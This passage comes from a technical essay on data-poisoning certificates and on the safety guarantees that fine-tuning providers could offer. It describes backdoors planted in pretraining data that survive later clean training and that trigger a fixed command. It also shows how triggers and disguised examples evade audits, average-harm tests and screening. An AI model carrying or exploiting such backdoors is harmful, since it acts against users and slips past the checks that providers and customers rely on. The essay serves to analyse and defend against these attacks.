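When partition and vote uses shards of a fixed size, the ceiling on *k* grows with the file, so the certified share of the file stays about the same instead of shrinking. The bound can therefore be meaningfully stated as a percentage, though a small one. In a file of 1,000 examples, the certificate covers far fewer corrupted examples than the simplest known attack needs, so it adds little.

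Suya and colleagues point out that *n* is usually unknown and hard to determine, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who can only add examples. It also seems to fail when the data are noisy. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 clean tosses to identify the more likely side with 90% confidence. For a record of a million tosses, the conjectured limit is therefore roughly 240 corrupted tosses. But the record will contain about 510,000 heads, so an attacker has to alter around 10,000 tosses to reverse the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair. The conjecture is probably best read as a rule for tasks with clear right answers.

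### Attackers who aim at a single prompt

A per-prompt certificate guards against an attacker who knows which prompt matters and corrupts the file to target it. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) study this kind of attack in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, for rules that sort inputs into two classes. They measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. If one of the rules is perfect on clean data and such an attacker replaces a share ε of the examples, the lowest achievable error is proportional to *d*ε.

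Kearns and Li's limit for an attacker without a target is roughly ε, so knowing the target can multiply the damage by about *d*. Suppose a file covers 100 unrelated questions equally, and an attacker can corrupt 1% of it. Without a target, the attacker can spoil the answer to about one question, which lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point. An attacker who knows which question will be tested can corrupt all of its examples, so the model can fail every test.

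Hanneke and colleagues' learner also certifies, for all but a fraction of about *d*ε of test inputs, that its prediction would withstand the replacement of roughly εN training examples.

Learners are more vulnerable when no rule predicts perfectly. Suppose the learner has to predict a toss of a nearly fair coin from a record of N earlier tosses, and the attacker sees the answer in advance. The record will be close to evenly split, so the attacker can almost always make the majority wrong by altering on the order of √N tosses. Hanneke and colleagues prove that any deterministic learner is vulnerable in this way.

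*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomness limits the damage. The learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's errors on the training data, so a few altered examples barely change these probabilities. The attacker can then add at most √(*d*ε) to the error, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee less. A suitable learner keeps this guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

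The square root matters most when ε is small. With *d* = 1 and ε = 1%, the added error is on the order of 10 percentage points instead of 1. Many questions people ask a language model have no single right answer, so this less favourable case may be more relevant. Neither result gives a usable number for a language model, though, because the VC dimension of such a large network is far too high.

### Bounding every reachable weight

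Partition and vote replaces one model with many. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) instead describes how to certify a single model by tracking every set of weights an attacker could have produced. Each weight starts as a single known number. At every training step, the algorithm calculates the largest and smallest gradients possible, given all the weights reachable so far and up to a fixed number of corrupted examples in the batch. It uses these gradients to widen the range of values each weight could have. After training, it checks whether any weights within the final ranges would change a given prediction.

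Training needs no change, except that the gradients must be clipped if the attacker can add arbitrary examples. Calculating the intervals usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, but they grow quickly. With batches of 32, a clipping threshold of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one replaced example per batch can shift a weight by up to 0.006 in either direction at each step. Over one pass through 10,000 examples, which takes 313 steps, that adds up to about 2. The intervals actually grow faster than this, because wider intervals allow a wider range of gradients at the next step.

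The method therefore works only for small networks, large batches and short training. Its bounds tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers, and on MNIST with flipped labels it never did better than partition and vote, which used 3,000 models. Its most relevant test fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on eye scans, in batches of 6,000. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch, or 10%, were wrong. This is a far larger share than partition and vote can certify with shards of 100 examples, but the test trained only one layer. The limit also applies to each batch, not to the whole file, so it is hard to use for a customer who knows only the total number of corrupted examples.

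### Learning from a few noisy comparisons

Another approach is to let the data influence the model as little as possible. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) introduce a gradient-free method that makes a small random change to some of the weights, tests the old and new versions on the whole dataset, and keeps only the result of the comparison. After *b* comparisons with two possible outcomes each, there are at most 2*ᵇ* possible final models, whatever the data contain.

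They bound the probability that corrupted data change the final model at all by

*b*(2*m* + 1)/√(2π*s*).

Here *b* is the number of comparisons, *s* is the number of examples or users that vote in each one (not the shard size), and *m* is the number of votes the attacker can alter in each. An attacker can reverse a comparison only if the honest vote was within *m* of a tie. A vote among many independent voters is rarely that close, and multiplying by *b* accounts for the risk in every comparison.

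The constant printed in the bound seems too small by a factor of two. Two fair votes tie half the time, but the formula behind the bound puts the chance of a tie at 28% at most. Even as printed, the bound guarantees nothing in Labiad and colleagues' experiments, which used 7,473 maths problems and 150 comparisons. For a single altered vote it is 450/217, or about 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take more than 3 million voters. The number of alterations it allows grows only with the square root of the number of voters, *s*, so the tolerated share shrinks as the dataset grows.

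The bound has the advantage of applying to the whole model, so when it holds, it covers every prompt at once. It also assumes the worst case, in which every comparison is nearly even, and real comparisons may be more clear-cut. But the method improves the model slowly. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy on maths problems by 2.0 points after 300 comparisons and 3.9 after 1,200, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 7.9. Labiad and colleagues present the method as a final step after other training, and the bound does not cover corrupted data in the earlier steps.

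### Harm outside the certificates

All these certificates compare a customer's model with the one that slightly different data would have produced. They don't show that either model is safe. Clean data can weaken safety, and under partition and vote it can do so in every shard. If 100 harmless examples are enough to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests, as in some of Guo and colleagues' runs, then all 500 models might vote for the same harmful answer. The certificate would then guarantee that this answer would stay the same after up to 249 changes to the data. A backdoor in the starting checkpoint would likewise carry over to every model. On the tolerance curve, a certificate can limit the rise above the clean harm rate but not the clean harm rate itself.

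Triggers are a partial exception, because a provider can count the votes on each prompt as it arrives, including one with a trigger that nobody knew about. If there are at most *k* planted examples, where *k* is the certified number, they can't have changed the answer. Wang and Feizi note that this protection assumes the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data. A certificate calculated in advance on a list of test prompts doesn't give this protection, because the list is unlikely to contain the trigger.

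Alignment is also much broader than anything these methods can certify. Stability concerns the exact wording of one answer to one prompt, and validity concerns one specified harmful output. Even if a certificate rules out a dangerous sentence, the model could still give the same advice in other words. This hardly mattered in the tool-calling experiment, because the agent had 150 tools and Ghitu and Wicker could treat every other valid call as harmful. But nobody can list every harmful answer a support assistant might give.

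## Guarantees a fine-tuning provider could offer

A provider that can't certify every answer could still make useful promises about the data, the training or the finished model. Large providers currently promise little of this kind, and none appears to publish what fraction of corrupted data its models can tolerate.

### What providers say now

After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a preset pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. These thresholds work like τ, but OpenAI's guide doesn't give their values or the number of test prompts. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

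OpenAI also rejects some training files before training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI called their files unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed the safety test although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same seed and settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These are isolated complaints, but a pass means little without the date and version of the test.

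OpenAI's checks will soon matter to few customers. The last customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. A job fails before training if the file contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only a record of whether the model was deployable, so customers can't find out later how close it came to failing.

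Google still offers tuning, and its tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers one of its newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an optional evaluation, which the sample code uses to score fluency.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies more on monitoring models in use. Its Nova Forge service lets companies build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that when customers deploy these models on Amazon SageMaker, automated classifiers check inputs and outputs for harmful content. AWS can suspend customers who break its rules. For the standard Nova Lite and Nova Pro models, AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that approved businesses can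 adjust the moderation settings, except for fixed controls such as those that protect children and privacy.

Fine-tuning also reduces a customer's legal protection. In its service terms, AWS promises to defend customers against claims that output from certain models infringes intellectual property. The promise excludes infringement that would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. Customers also bear the liability if they use AWS's AI services for clinical decisions or in systems where a failure could seriously injure someone. A provider that guaranteed alignment after fine-tuning would take on responsibility where AWS now leaves it to the customer.

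### Screening the data

The weakest guarantee describes only what the provider did:

> We ran version 4 of our content filter on every example in this file before training, and we removed everything it flagged.

A provider could guarantee that its filter checks every fine-tuning example. A log showing skipped examples would falsify this. But the guarantee could be true even if the filter is useless, since it doesn't specify the share of corrupted examples that the filter catches. The provider could strengthen it by publishing a catch rate for each kind of corruption.

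Published detection rates for deliberate attacks aren't reassuring. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. At its best, it caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Basic content moderation of the datasets couldn't detect these attacks. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag about six of them, along with about ten benign ones. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who tried three times would get at least one job through 82% of the time.

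The agent also struggled with harmless data that weakens safety slightly and by accident, which is the more likely problem for an honest customer.

### Auditing a random sample

If people read a random sample of the file, the provider can put a limit on the corrupted share. Each example in the sample is clean with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that *n* examples are all clean is (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives

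*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

The table shows how many examples reviewers must read for a 95% chance of recognising at least one corrupted example.

| Corrupted share | If reviewers recognise every corrupted example | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The firm with 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 should therefore check about 300 examples instead of 100. A provider whose reviewers read 3,000 could say:

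> Our reviewers read 3,000 random examples from the final file and recognised none as corrupted. With 95% confidence, less than 0.1% of the file is corrupted in ways they can recognise.

Checking 3,000 random examples at a minute each takes 50 hours. If the provider found one corrupted example, it could still state a limit, but the limit would rise from 0.10% to about 0.16%. A second random sample could falsify the claim that at most 0.1% of the data is corrupted. If that claim is true, another 3,000 examples would contain at most three corrupted ones on average, and the chance of finding ten or more would be at most about one in 900.

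The guarantee covers only errors that reviewers can recognise. The provider can measure how well they do this by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue, but not to the training file. If reviewers catch all of 59 known errors, the provider can be 95% confident that they recognise at least 95% of such errors. The test does not measure how well they recognise other kinds, such as number lists that look harmless but carry a hidden trait.

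A limit on the share of corrupted examples also doesn't rule out a backdoor in a large file, since 0.1% of 100,000 examples is 100, which may be enough to create one. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of *m* corrupted examples, reviewers have to read a random fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*) of the file. If 50 examples are corrupted, that is 5.8% of the file, or about 580 examples in a file of 10,000 and 5,800 in a file of 100,000.

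Small files are much easier to check. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100 examples and puts quality far above quantity. One person can read all 100 in an afternoon, which removes sampling error and leaves only the problem of recognizing corrupted examples.

The customer may have to read and audit the data itself, because customers often choose a cloud service that keeps its staff away from their data. AWS, for instance, promises not to access a customised model on its Bedrock service except to run the service or comply with the law. If the customer does the audit, the provider can explain how to do it but can't vouch for the result.

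### Testing the finished model

A test of the model uses the same arithmetic, with prompts in place of training examples. If the harm rate is *h*, the chance of no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts is (1 − *h*)*ⁿ*, so a test without failures puts *h* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The provider could then say:

> The finished model gave no harmful answers to 3,000 prompts chosen at random from the customer's past support questions. With 95% confidence, its harm rate on such questions is below 0.1%.

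This guarantee is stronger than an audit because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising corrupted data. It covers harm from mistakes reviewers missed and even from clean data. A higher harm rate in a fresh sample of the same kind of questions would falsify it.

The test prompts have to be independent and resemble the prompts that the model will receive. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes a tool in which one GPT-4o model generates hostile prompts and another labels the answers. Such prompts can be harsher than ordinary questions, but 3,000 variations on 20 ideas give much less information than 3,000 independent prompts. If the labeling model misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

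Setting a separate limit for each category requires far more prompts. Qi and colleagues' test has 30 instructions per category, so a model that passed all 30 in one category could still have a harm rate as high as 9.5% there. Showing that the harm rate is below 1% in each of OpenAI's 13 categories would take about 300 prompts per category, or 3,900 in total, with no failures.

Retraining until a model passes also undermines the test. If passing means giving no harmful answers to 300 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing. If a customer trains 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Both OpenAI and Microsoft suggest that customers whose models fail should improve their data and try again. A provider can allow for 20 attempts by using 600 fresh prompts each time, which keeps the chance that any of these models passes below 5%.

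The result applies to one set of weights with one set of sampling settings. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, made from two base models and two datasets, partly to check whether safety scores are repeatable when a model samples its answers at random. A rate per answer also understates the risk from repeated attempts. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who asks 32 times has about a 3% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

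Triggers are the biggest gap in a guarantee based on the average harm rate. A model that misbehaves every time it sees a trigger can still have an average harm rate below 0.1% if the trigger appears in only one prompt in 2,000. This may hardly matter to an honest customer whose users never type the trigger, but an attacker who knows it can use it in every prompt, and then the average doesn't measure the risk.

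### Publishing a tolerance curve

An audit and a model test describe one customer's file and one model. A published tolerance curve could help customers decide how much cleaning they need before they pay for training:

> We fine-tuned this model with our standard recipe on files of 10,000 support examples. When up to 2% of the examples gave outdated policies, the harm rate on our published test stayed below 3% in all five runs at each percentage we tested.

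The customer has to assume that their file resembles the provider's in size, clean data and errors. Harm rates well above 3% in repeated runs would cast serious doubt on the curve. The provider's statement covers only outdated policies, so a finding that 0.5% bad medical advice makes the model dishonest would not contradict it.

If all five runs stay below the limit, the chance that the next run exceeds it could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs, all below the limit. The provider should therefore publish the result of every run and still test each customer's finished model.

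A useful set of curves would also vary the file size, because some kinds of harm depend on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share. Five shares, three file sizes and five seeds make 75 runs for one kind of corruption, or 300 for four kinds. The provider would have to repeat these runs for each new base model, and a model may be available for less than two years. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, dated April 14, 2025, will shut down exactly 21 months after that date.

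This cost seems manageable for a large provider that fine-tunes small adapters. The curves would also complement an audit. A customer who estimates from an audit that outdated policies make up less than 0.5% of the data could read the expected harm rate from the curve, then check that rate by testing the finished model. A service such as Tinker, where customers write their own training loop, could publish curves only for recipes that it supplies.

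### Certifying narrow outputs

A certificate removes the need to guess what kind of corruption the file contains:

> For this request, no change to 50 or fewer training examples could have made the system call a different tool.

The statement assumes that the provider assigned each example to a shard by its content alone, that training is reproducible and that nobody has tampered with the starting model. Finding 50 or fewer changes to the file that lead to a different call would falsify the statement and show that the proof or the software has a mistake.

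A certificate like this suits a support assistant's actions better than its conversation, because the assistant might have only three actions: issuing a refund, passing the case to a person or closing it.

Ghitu and Wicker suggest showing certificates to users. In their example, an assistant at a financial firm proposes to transfer money to a client. For each part of the transfer, the user can see how many training examples an attacker would have had to alter to change it. A warning appears wherever the number is low, so the user knows which details to check by hand.

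The system runs 500 models for each call, so certifying every call would take about 500 times as much computation as using a single model. A firm could reserve the ensemble for risky actions, such as large refunds. If those made up 1% of calls, total computation would be about six times that of a single model. This may be worthwhile when a mistake is expensive, but probably not for a typical support assistant.

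### Faults in the starting model

All of these guarantees depend on the provider's starting model. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues took models whose pretraining data was 0.1% corrupted and trained them further in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in ordinary work, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These figures again allow 32 attempts per prompt, so 92.7% means at least 8% of single answers contained the planted command. That is still far too high for an agent that runs commands on someone's computer.

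Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The models produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The final success rate rose from 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Commercial models are much larger, so the trend is worrying, but nobody has tested it at that scale. The planted behaviour was a single fixed command, and it is unclear whether subtler behaviour would survive equally well.

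A provider can't find such a backdoor by screening or auditing the customer's file, because the backdoor is in the starting model. A tolerance curve doesn't help either, since every run used to measure it starts from that same model. An honest guarantee therefore has to exclude faults in the starting model or include separate evidence about that model. A company that trained the model itself could describe where the pretraining data came from and how it was screened, but a company that resells other companies' models usually can't provide this information. AWS classes the outside models on Bedrock as third-party content with their own terms.

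### Which customers the guarantees help

An honest customer probably gets the best value from an audit followed by a test on realistic prompts, since both are cheap and they cover different problems. Tolerance curves would also be useful if providers published them, and certificates make sense for a few high-stakes actions.

Audits, curves and certificates offer hardly any protection against a malicious customer, who can corrupt the whole file. An audit would quickly expose a file full of openly harmful answers, but not a file full of disguised harmful examples. The customer could also easily get a certificate, because 500 models trained on bad data can agree on a bad action.

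Testing the finished model is more useful here, because an openly harmful model should fail the tests however the customer trained it. But the provider won't know the trigger if a malicious customer has planted one, so it also needs controls that work while the model is in use. Classifiers like those of AWS can catch harmful answers whatever caused them, at least when the harm is visible in the text. For agents, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues recommend restricting which commands can run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls also offer some protection against faults in the starting model.

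Guarantees about malicious customers are in effect made to the public, and they can cover only the provider's own models. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out in a policy brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Strict checks can reduce some of this added risk, but a customer who fails them can still download an open model and train it elsewhere.

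### Two specimen statements

A provider could defend the following statement today if it had done the work and obtained these results:

> Our reviewers read 3,000 of the 10,000 examples in the final file, chosen at random, and recognised no corrupted ones. With 95% confidence, at most eight examples in the file are corrupted in ways they can recognise. We trained one model on this file and tested it once. It gave no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen support questions, so its harm rate on such questions is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. It complied with 12 of 600 randomly chosen harmful requests from our test collection, so its harm rate on that collection is below 3.3%, also with 95% confidence. Both harm rates are as scored by our judge model. These limits apply to this model at its current settings. They do not rule out hidden triggers or faults in the starting model.

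The limit of eight comes from reading 30% of the file. If the file had nine corrupted examples, a sample that large would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. Each of the three limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the provider can be at least 85% confident that all three hold. The customer might reasonably want a lower rate on harmful requests, but they would know what they were accepting.

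No provider could defend this shorter statement, although customers would probably prefer it:

> Our models stay aligned as long as no more than 2% of your data is corrupted.

A guarantee that a model will stay safe if up to 2% of its fine-tuning data is corrupted doesn't specify the kind of corruption, the size of the file, the training recipe or the safety test. In a file of 100,000 examples, it would allow 2,000 corrupted ones, about 40 times as many as a simple backdoor needed in several experiments. It would also cover customers with no corrupted data, even though some models become unsafe after training on 100 harmless examples.
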